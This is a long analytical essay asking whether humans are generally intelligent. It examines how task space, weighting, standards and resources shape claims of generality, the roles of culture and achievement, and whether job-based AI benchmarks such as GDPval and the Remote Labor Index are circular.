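# Are humans generally intelligent? The problem of defining breadth of cognition without human-centric bias

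## What does it mean to call a mind generally intelligent?

A generally intelligent mind can learn and do many different kinds of things, while a specialist mind can do only one or a few. Humans are the usual example, since a person can learn to read, drive, cook, keep accounts and argue about politics, while a chess program can only play chess. Philosophers, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all use the idea of general intelligence. Computer scientists have also named a research goal after it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which most people mean a machine whose range of abilities matches a human's. Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for the g factor, a statistical summary of how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Here, "generality" and "breadth" mean the range of tasks a mind can take on, whereas the g factor describes differences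 among people.

Researchers disagree about whether humans are generally intelligent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, had defended the opposite view against LeCun in December 2025, calling brains "extremely general". The two men know much the same facts about what people can and can't do, and much of their disagreement is over what "general" means.

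### Four things to fill in

Anyone who calls a mind general also needs to specify which tasks count (the task space), how much each one counts (the weighting), how well the mind has to do a task to get credit for it (the standard of success), and what it may use, such as time, memory, tools and teaching (the resources).

Suppose a woman's neighbours call her handy, meaning that she can do at least two thirds of the repairs a house needs. They have six jobs in mind: unblocking a sink, changing a tap washer, putting up a shelf, painting a room, replacing a light switch and tiling a bathroom floor. With her own toolbox and a free Saturday for each job, she can do all but the last two. That is four out of six, or two thirds, so she is handy.

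A woman who can do four of six household jobs to her neighbours' easygoing standard counts as handy, but other tests can give a different result even though she starts with the same skills. If the list also includes roof slates, a boiler service and the rewiring of a kitchen, none of which she can do, she manages only four out of nine and no longer counts as handy. She also fails if the original six jobs are weighted by what a tradesman would charge, because she can't tile and the floor may well cost more than the other five together. If the six jobs count equally but the finish must satisfy a professional, she scores two out of six, because her shelf slopes and her paintwork has drips. With the longer list and the neighbours' standard, she may manage all nine if she has a year of evening classes, a tile cutter and an electrician for a friend.

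Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the same four items into mathematics. For a finite list of tasks, the score comes to

G = Σ w(t) · s(t, B)

where the sum runs over every task t in the task space, w(t) is the weight of that task (the weights add up to 1), and s(t, B) is how well the mind does on it, from 0 to 1, within a budget B of computation, memory, practice, time and outside tools. Majumdar also gives a version with a pass mark, closer to what the neighbours had in mind: a mind is broad if the tasks on which it reaches the mark carry at least some stated share of the total weight. Until someone supplies all four items, on this view, "general" has no truth value at all.

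Majumdar proves in a few lines that changing the weighting alone can flip the verdict. If a mind does one task well and another badly, it passes when all the weight is on the first and fails when all the weight is on the second. This shows that a claim of generality needs a weighting, but since nobody would measure breadth by a single task, it leaves open whether sensible weightings disagree. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think they do. For any formula that reduces a mind's abilities to one number, they expect another formula, about as plausible, to give a very different number.

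Resources matter just as much, and they explain much of the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun. Hassabis claims that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite memory, time and attention, people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true. Tools raise a further difficulty. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing machines against people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a machine together with its built-in tools. They admit that this resembles deciding that a person "becomes more intelligent when given access to a calculator". To partly address this, they would give the people in the comparison group the same tools.

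### Broader than others, or broad outright

"Humans can learn a wider range of things than any other known animal" is a comparative claim, whereas "Humans are general" is an absolute one if it makes no comparison with other creatures and relies on a standard that mentions no species. People easily move from one claim to the other without noticing, but the two claims need different support.

A comparative claim still has the four blanks in it, but whoever makes it fills them in the same way for both parties, and often the answer hardly depends on how. Chilson and Schwitzgebel oppose ranking minds on a single scale, yet even they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The "almost" is needed because one mind ranks at least level with another under every possible weighting only if it does at least as well on every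 task, and even a pocket calculator beats humans at arithmetic. So the comparative claim rests on the judgement, which seems safe, that the weightings favouring the calculator are silly.

The absolute claim involves no comparison with other minds, so someone has to specify what kind of breadth counts and how much is enough. Having the greatest breadth of any known animal doesn't settle this, just as the tallest person in a room isn't necessarily tall.

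### Doing a task and being able to learn it

Saying what a mind "can" do involves another choice, about which facts to take into account. The philosopher David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) gives the standard treatment. It argues that to say something can happen is to say that its happening is consistent with certain facts, and that the context of the conversation determines which facts. Given only the facts about the larynx and the nervous system, Lewis can speak Finnish and an ape can't. But if we also count the fact that he never learnt the language, Lewis can't speak it either.

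Claims about breadth also depend on what we hold fixed. If a mind's range is what it can do today, we hold fixed what it has already learnt, and most adults look rather narrow because they can't do things like set a broken bone or read Tamil. If its range is what it could learn, we hold only the brain and body fixed, and the same adults look far broader. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI partly by whether they concern learning or doing, and partly by scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

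In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines general intelligence in terms of learning, as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". This is close to what most people mean, who would include things they could do if they tried. But if "sufficient" means "however much it takes", no failure could count against a mind, since its defenders could always say that it needed longer. A claim about learning therefore has content only if it sets some limit on the time and the teaching.

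A second risk is inferring that someone can do something merely because their doing it is compatible with the facts. *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026) objects to Lewis that a person's speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump's being president, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the person can speak Finnish relative to that fact. Likewise, if nothing known about the brain rules out a human's learning some skill, it doesn't yet follow that a human can learn it. Somebody has to have learnt it, or there has to be an account of how the learning would go.

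### One person or the whole species

Talk of human generality often conflates what one person can do with what people can do collectively. Almost every human job has somebody who can do it, but nobody can do them all. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish an educated individual, who has a broad range of everyday abilities such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly, from humanity, which has members who specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. An intermediate claim is about what a person could become, depending on upbringing. Most newborns could grow up to be a nurse, a carpenter or a tax lawyer, though no life is long enough to learn every trade.

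The species also has knowledge, built up and passed on, that no member has alone. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer-based experiment in which people and simulated learners produced virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when it was easy to learn from others and the population was large but only partly connected. Because the result is about complexity, it bears more directly on the difficulty of what humans manage together than on its variety. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* goes further and treats whole societies as "collective brains", in a world too complicated for even the cleverest person to recreate.

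A fair comparison of human intelligence with other kinds depends on whether the mind being compared is one person or the whole species. If it is one person, then schools, libraries and colleagues are resources, and anyone comparing that person with an ape or a machine must specify how much the person may use them. If it is the species, those resources are part of the mind, and the fair comparison is with other species or with whole populations of machines.

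### Generality, capability and the human level

Generality is also distinct from capability, which is the difficulty of the tasks a mind can do. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has a great deal of capability and almost no generality. A five-year-old can talk, climb, draw, count, tell lies and dress herself, but none of it very well, so she has a great deal of generality and little capability.

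The Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, builds on this contrast. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it, performance is the "depth" of a system's abilities and generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches "a target performance threshold". The two can therefore be separated only once someone has set the threshold, and raising it narrows the range of any mind. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by including difficulty in the definition. Every mind with limited resources fails at some point, and a general mind copes with everything up to a certain level of difficulty. A plain average doesn't capture this pattern. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes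 two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

"Human level" is a third concept, and its meaning depends on which humans are used for comparison. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the Levels of AGI framework, in which a "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. Burnell and colleagues instead use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and place a machine within that sample on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Majumdar objects that people vary too much in upbringing, schooling and available tools for "human" to name a fixed point. Stipulating a sample, as Burnell and colleagues do, is one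 answer to this objection, but it has odd results.

They write, for instance, that a system which lags behind humans in even one of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the sample's median, most people lag too. At most half the sample can be above the median on all ten, and if the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Scores on mental tests tend to correlate, so the real figure should lie between the two. A machine held to this standard therefore has to match a composite that is broader than most of the people in the sample.

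A mind could be generally intelligent without performing at human level. Humans evolved specialized abilities for walking, throwing and outwitting one another, in addition to whatever lets them learn so many unrelated subjects. A mind with the general ability but not the specialized ones could be weaker than a human overall, and worse than most humans at most things, yet still able to learn far more kinds of things than a chimpanzee can. Defining AGI as human-level AI therefore assumes a link between generality and human-level performance that may hold only in humans, the only species in which anyone has looked for it.

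### Human-centric bias

Human-centric bias, or anthropocentrism, means choosing tasks, weights or standards because they suit humans, and then treating the result as neutral. A dolphin could make the same kind of mistake by including communication by echolocation in an intelligence test. Humans can't do this, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe, and the dolphin might conclude that they are unintelligent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) locates the fault in the choice of criteria. People who ask which species is the most successful tend to measure success by technology and culture, which are themselves products of human intelligence.

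Choosing human tasks to test intelligence is harmless if the choice is explicit. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can run an office has good reason to test it on office work. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as a fact about minds in general. This mistake is hard to avoid because, as Bakshi says, human intelligence is the only agreed case of general intelligence we can study, and that case alone can't show which of its features are part of being generally intelligent and which are particular to humans.

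Humans are generally intelligent almost by definition if the term means reaching the usual human standard, with the usual human resources, on the things people do, weighted by how much people care about them. If it means succeeding at every possible task, then no finite thing is generally intelligent, including humans. Any sense of "general" that makes the claim neither trivially true nor plainly false would need a set of tasks that was not drawn up with humans in mind, and on which a finite mind could do well or fail.

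## Why does it seem obvious that humans are generally intelligent?

Most people who call humans generally intelligent are thinking of what humans have achieved, and have never thought about sets of tasks. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun pointed out that humans are far worse than computers at chess, and called human generality "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied that it was amazing humans had invented chess, science and the 747 at all, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

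The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses animals to make a similar case in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short encyclopaedia entry. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but a person who has seen both can think up a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another example in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can swim miles down, but each would die in the other's environment. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in metal vessels they designed.

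### The argument from achievement

Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans build dams, skyscrapers and moon rockets, and do a great many other things that seem to have little in common.
2. They have no instincts for these things, and natural selection can't have prepared them for each one, because their ancestors never did them.
3. No other known animal does more than a few of them, so one species leads in many unrelated fields at once.
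4. If each lead had a separate cause, this would be a remarkable coincidence.
5. So humans probably have some ability to learn, useful in all these fields, that other animals lack or have much less of.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the premises. It is an explanation that would make them unsurprising, so a better explanation could replace it.

The record of achievement belongs to the species, since nobody has built a moon rocket alone, and it includes what people do with tools. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that humans depend on a very specific environment, and they name the deep sea and the middle of the sky as places where almost all human plans would quickly fail. Yudkowsky and Soares count the same two places as human successes. Both pairs have their facts right, because a person would die in the deep sea without equipment but can survive there in a submarine. It is fair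 to count the submarine for this argument, because designing it was the achievement.

The premise about instinct is right about finished skills. As Yudkowsky says, humans haven't had time to evolve to suit cars or algebra. But evolution could still have supplied the abilities those skills are built from. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, couldn't see how natural selection would have given foragers a brain fit for astrophysics, and he turned to creationism. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies in *the brain* that selection gave our ancestors intuitive theories about rocks, tools, plants, animals and one another, and that scientists still use them. If he is right, a rocket engineer may be using abilities that evolved for making spears.

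Some sceptics conclude that humans are specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in 2017 that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the human problem must be much broader, since humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. He also expects that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-shaped robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Another difficulty for Chollet is that nobody in 1800 would have listed spaceflight among the problems of being human. If it belongs on the list only because humans turned out to be capable of it,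 then humans would count as specialists whatever they did.

Human success in many fields is more surprising, and needs more explanation, when the fields are unrelated. Dams, skyscrapers and moon rockets are fairly closely related, since all of them need mathematics, good materials and thousands of workers. Adding violin sonatas, contract law, smallpox vaccine and sourdough bread strengthens the case for a common cause, but that cause needn't be a way of learning. Humans also have nimble hands, speech and a long childhood, each of which helps in many fields. An animal with a human's ability to learn but a dolphin's flippers would not build skyscrapers. Still, hands don't explain how humans learn algebra, and chimpanzees have hands too, so an ability to learn is probably a large part of the explanation.

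Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what this ability might be like with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises each route she needs, to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map until she knows it. Alice may well be quicker on her regular trips, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic and even design streets for another town. The example shows how one learner can get more use out of the same town than another. But a map only helps with streets, and the example doesn't show that anything helps in the same way with every subject.

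The argument also requires the fields to look unrelated, or there is no coincidence to explain, and to involve much the same mental work, or one ability couldn't explain success in all of them. Both can be true, since navigating a ship and surveying land look different and both use trigonometry. But the more mental work the fields share, the fewer kinds of thinking they require, so humans might have produced a huge variety of things with a rather small range of thinking.

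### Why the argument supports only a comparison

If the argument works, it supports the comparative claim that humans have broader cognition than other animals. Experiments on apes can test that claim more directly, but the difference in achievement is already good evidence for it.

A record of human achievements is not enough to support the absolute claim, because it contains only successes. Suppose a locksmith says he can open any lock and, as proof, shows a drawer full of locks he has opened. He may well be the best locksmith in town, but the drawer doesn't show what share of all locks he can open. To find out, someone else would have to choose the locks and count his failures. To test humans in the same way, someone would have to choose the tasks without consulting the record of human achievements.

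In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that "we aren't absolutely general." Even the Moon has a good deal in common with the Earth, such as the charge of an electron, and he says human intelligence would stop working in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. He and Soares also admit, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality. They can say loosely that a more general mind can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they can't say how to measure that range, which they find unsatisfying. The claim that humans are absolutely general needs such a measure, but the comparative claim hardly depends on one.

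Human achievements may not require much general intelligence. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's blog post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) asked why humans can specialise in thousands of fields for which evolution has produced no specialist, such as chemical engineering, if general intelligence is a poor way to get things done. Armstrong conceded that humans are extremely successful, but said that, as far as he could tell, they didn't rank particularly high on any measure of intelligence that wasn't modelled on them. He gave no scores to support this. He also thought that a minimum of understanding and planning might be enough to achieve a lot. If so, reaching the Moon doesn't show that humans have much general intelligence.

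### The objection from culture

Another explanation is that human achievement comes mostly from accumulated culture. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats humans occupy. People rely on methods that earlier generations developed gradually, often without understanding why they work. Much of the paper's evidence comes from people who lost these methods or never had them.

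In 1846 Sir John Franklin's expedition, the best equipped in British polar history, got stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had a large library, food for three years and about two years to learn to live off the island, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904. He got the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

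The Inuit could lose these methods too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered all of these and could have used them, but they couldn't work out how to make them. They got them back only when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862.

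People can also improve a tool without understanding it. A hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots further may copy its thickness, taper and plaited sinew, even though only the plaiting matters. As long as hunters copy good bows more often than bad ones, bows get better. Relying on one's own reasoning can even be dangerous. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it safe, but doses of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who trusted her own judgement might stop treating the root when the bitterness had gone, and slowly poison her family.

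The timing of human achievement also suggests that culture matters. Archaeologists have long debated why modern anatomy appeared so much earlier than modern behaviour, a gap that the philosopher Kim Sterelny addresses in a paper abstracted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans*. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those of creatures with limited minds and no cultural learning. An observer 100,000 years ago would have found few remarkable human achievements, even though people may have had much the same brains as ours. Derex and Boyd suggest that the later change could have begun when groups started to interact differently.

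But culture can't be the whole explanation, because a species has to be unusually good at learning to accumulate much of it. Boyd and colleagues accept this. They describe a sharp break between humans and even their closest relatives in the capacity to learn from others, and note that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and failed. Amundsen is also evidence for human breadth, since within two winters he learnt the skills of a people his ancestors had never met.

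The first humans also had no culture to inherit. Yudkowsky remarks that civilisation taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". Somebody also has to come up with the things that others copy, and in Derex and Boyd's experiment people's ability to reason played an important part in producing new ideas. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) finds that learners must know a minimum amount before social learning can take hold, because otherwise they give one another nothing reliable to copy. Social learning also fails among learners who know so much that they don't need it.

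Chollet's evidence for the role of culture in intelligence included children who had grown up in the wild and could no longer acquire language. Yudkowsky compares them to the visual cortex, which doesn't develop well without visual input. Genes can depend on anything that was always present while a species evolved, and human children always had other people around them. So these cases show that human learning needs other people, but not how much of the ability comes from them.

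It is also unclear how large an advantage humans needed at the start. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that small changes to an ape-like mind, in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention, were enough to make learning from others more important. People then built surroundings that were easier to learn from, and evolution favoured people who could use them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes that teaching, faithful copying and innovation evolved as adaptations to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who moved between camps and cooperated with people they weren't related to. If either account is right, human learning ability is partly a cause and partly a result of the human way of life.

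The comparative claim still holds despite the objection, but the ability behind it may differ from the one the argument from achievement suggests. If inherited methods explain most human achievements, humans stand out largely because they can learn what the people around them know. This ability is still broad, since the same child could learn to hunt seals or to practise tax law. But the achievements of the species would then be a poor guide to what any one person could work out alone.

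### Why people might be mistaken about it

Both sides also have psychological explanations of why their opponents are wrong. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, and they suspect that self-flattery plays a part. This is at least partly plausible. Humans can't sense electric fields in water, for instance, but swimmers don't feel that anything is missing.

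Believers in a shared ability reply that people overlook it because they notice how tasks differ on the surface. An ancient Greek would have thought that a ship's captain and a smith did quite different work, and had no reason to guess that both used the same part of the brain to correct their movements. People also compare themselves with one another far more often than with chimpanzees, so they notice that one friend is good at languages and another is good with engines, and take for granted the abilities both friends share. Some believers add that learning about the brain has already made different tasks look more alike and will probably continue to, so we should assume now that tasks have more in common than we can see.

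Brain researchers could also find more separate mechanisms, though. The psychologist Howard Gardner, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, argues that humans come prepared for several specific intellectual operations instead of having one all-purpose mechanism. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single ability covers both picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving word puzzles.

Both biases may be real, and the same person could have both. But someone biased towards a belief would hold it whether or not it was true. A mind could feel complete whether it had three blind spots or three billion, so that feeling doesn't show how many it has. People who overlook the mental work that tasks share could likewise be overlooking a lot of it or very little. To find out, researchers have to study how brains do different tasks, and look for tasks that other animals or machines can do and humans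 can't.

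## Is it circular to judge breadth by the range of jobs humans do?

A list of jobs seems a fairer test of human breadth than a record of achievements. It includes dull work as well as building moon rockets, and the statisticians who compile it aren't trying to prove anything about intelligence. It covers hundreds of occupations, and humans do all of them.

An occupation gets onto the list of jobs only if some human can do the work and other people want it done enough to pay for it. No human can smell heroin through a suitcase, so customs services use dogs, and the occupation is dog handler. Employers also fit jobs to the people available. If a task is too much for one person, they split it between two, write a checklist, or buy a machine for the hard part. So if we use the list of jobs as the task space, the finding that humans can do everything on it follows from how the list was made.

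Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks, which all count equally. Humans can do 60 of them. An alien species can also do 60, including 15 that humans can do. Each species pays its members for the things they can do, so each has a list of 60 jobs and scores 100% on it. Each scores 25% on the other's list and 6% on the full thousand. Human economists might conclude that humans are general and the aliens are specialists, but alien economists would have equally good data for the opposite conclusion.

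We shouldn't treat the 6% as the true score, because it depends on counting 895 tasks that neither species can do. Together the two species can do 105 tasks (60 + 60 − 15), and if only those count, each species scores 57%. The example stipulates that there are 1,000 tasks, but in real life somebody would have to say what the other 895 were and why they should count. The argument that humans are general because they do a wide range of human jobs fails because it is circular, but its failure doesn't show that humans are narrow.

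### Two claims and one charge

Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI researchers to give up generality as a goal, distinguish two claims about human generality. The first is that an average educated person is general because of everyday abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning. The second is that humanity is general because its members can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to chess. Goldfeder and colleagues say that both claims err by "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm".

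The charge of circularity fits the claim that humans can specialise in "any given task". The examples are all things that humans already do for a living or for fun, though the phrase sounds as if it covers everything. If "any task" means any task in which humans specialise, the claim is true, but it would be equally true of any species and its own specialities.

The charge of circularity fits the claim about the average person less well. Planning and spatial reasoning aren't jobs, and nothing in the meaning of "planning" guarantees that humans can do it. The list may be a biased sample that favors things humans are good at and omits others, such as echolocation. That would be a real fault, but a longer list could correct it, whereas a longer list of jobs would still be circular.

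Much of their case rests on chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player ever, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They also call it hubris to describe the average person as general when she can't play like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. But these examples show limits in capability, which don't establish a lack of breadth. A mind that could learn every game ever invented would still be very broad, even if it lost to a specialist program at each one.

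Chess does show that humans set the standard for each job as well as the list of jobs. Employers ask for about what a good human applicant can do, so they don't require typists to type 5,000 words a minute. If the standard were the best that any machine could do, humans would fail at some of the work.

### From Nilsson's test to OpenAI's charter

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed judging machines by the jobs they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his view that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". This became known as the employment test. In his lecture slides, Nilsson puts it next to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and lists sample jobs, including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

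Nilsson's employment test is not circular as he put it, because he wanted to know whether a machine had reached the human level, and human jobs are a sensible measure of that. It becomes circular when "general" replaces "human-level". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) presents the test as more demanding than one requiring a robot to earn a university degree, and treats Nilsson's "human-level AI" as another name for AGI. If the two terms mean the same thing, a machine that can do all human jobs is general by definition, and so are the humans who already do them.

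OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson only required a machine to be able to do the work, not to do it better than people. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition excludes every human, since nobody outperforms other people at most kinds of work. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system could qualify by one measure but not another. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less emphasis on AGI.

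Goldfeder and colleagues list this definition twice in their table of failed ones, once because it covers only work with economic value and so isn't really general, and once because the set of tasks to test would keep growing, so nobody could assess it. The second objection seems too strong. Someone testing a machine doesn't have to try every job as long as the sample is fair, just as a pollster doesn't have to ask every voter.

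### How researchers sample the jobs

OpenAI's own sample is GDPval, a set of work tasks for testing AI models. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had a language model label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks given more weight. They selected 44 of the 831 occupations in the wage data.

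Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two investigators' reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compare the machine's work with a human professional's without being told which is which.

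GDPval leaves out manual work, including Nilsson's example of a housekeeping cleaner. It also excludes work that involves talking to other people, using a firm's own software, handling personal information or relying heavily on unwritten know-how. Its instructions contain everything the machine needs, whereas real workers often have to find out what their boss wants.

In the original GDPval study by Patwardhan and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of the tasks. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a third-party version of the test, but that ranking compares models with one another, not with people.

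*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), by other researchers, expands the sample with 83 new tasks from 36 more occupations, including purchasing managers and bioinformatics scientists. That brings the total to 80 occupations, still only about a tenth of the number in the wage data.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses jobs that clients have paid for. The team started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that need physical labour, such as local photography, and those where the results take time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. They also removed work that is hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which left 43 categories. They then advertised for freelancers willing to sell samples of past work, and added some projects from elsewhere.

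After more filtering, 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories remained. Tutoring is missing because it needs conversation with the client, and project management because it needs a team. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each project. One of the longer projects asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

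The best system managed this for 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% by July 2026. Scale Labs, which runs the human judging, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

The circularity is clear in Mazeika and colleagues' index. Every project in it comes with a freelancer's finished work, so the index excludes any project that a client advertised but nobody could complete, and the human score was 100% before testing began.

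The two benchmarks also show how much a score depends on which jobs are included. GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both consist of digital work that people do for money, and both measure how often the machine's result is at least as good as a professional's. But GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of design, video and audio, and its projects take people about four times as long.

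The length of a job alone doesn't seem to explain why AI models fail at it. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on Remote Labor Index jobs that take humans longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Working hours show how hard a job is for humans, and another kind of mind may find different jobs hard.

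A third benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, falls between these two. It has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model on its leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Someone estimating the share of human work that machines can do could therefore get a figure anywhere from a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on the benchmark they chose.

### What a list of jobs measures well

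For some purposes, it doesn't matter that the list consists of human jobs. A government that wants to know how much paid work machines could take over is asking about replacing human labour, so it should look at the work people now do for pay. It also makes sense to give more weight to work with a larger wage bill.

Even here, which AI ranks higher can depend on whether we weight projects equally or by what clients paid for them. In the first results from the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but clients had paid $1,180 for the projects GPT-5 completed and $858 for those Grok 4 completed.

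A high score also wouldn't mean that machines could replace the workers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and cut off from the rest of a business. They expect that if machines could do all these tasks, people would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham, has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tests cover one small employer, but they include the untidy parts of work that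 the larger benchmarks leave out.

A machine might also replace workers without doing any of their tasks. In a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that new technology often transforms a whole process. Email, for example, left letter sorters with less work because people sent fewer letters.

The list of jobs has faults as a measure of breadth besides circularity. It leaves out unpaid activities, such as raising one's own children, making friends laugh and finding the way home. A five-year-old can do many things badly, but she would score zero on either benchmark because no client would accept her work.

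Weighting tasks by wages is also an odd way to measure a mind. Before electronic calculators, some people were paid specifically to do arithmetic, but almost nobody is now. Arithmetic therefore counts for less in a wage-weighted measure, even though humans are no worse at it than they were.

### The reply from new occupations

Defenders of human generality can reply that nobody fixed the list of jobs in advance. Human brains evolved long before most of today's jobs existed, including those of radiographers, tax lawyers and air traffic controllers. People learnt these new jobs, often within a few years of their appearing, which they couldn't have done if humans were capable only of what evolution had prepared them for.

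New kinds of work are still appearing that natural selection can't have prepared anyone for. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* describes a growing trade in correcting AI output, with 10,760 listings on one freelance website between August 2025 and June 2026. One editor spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck, whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet.

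Mazeika and colleagues offer a version of the same reply. When calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people retrained for other work, which the calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to general cognitive skills, which humans have and calculators lack. This is surely right as a comparison with calculators.

The reply does make the test less circular. Suppose that, of the 60 tasks humans can do in the earlier example, evolution prepared them for only 20, and they learnt the other 40 later. Another species might have started with 20 tasks and never learnt any more. Both species would still score 100% on their own lists, and humans would have done so however long their list was. So the growth of the list, rather than the perfect score, is evidence that humans can go beyond what they evolved to do.

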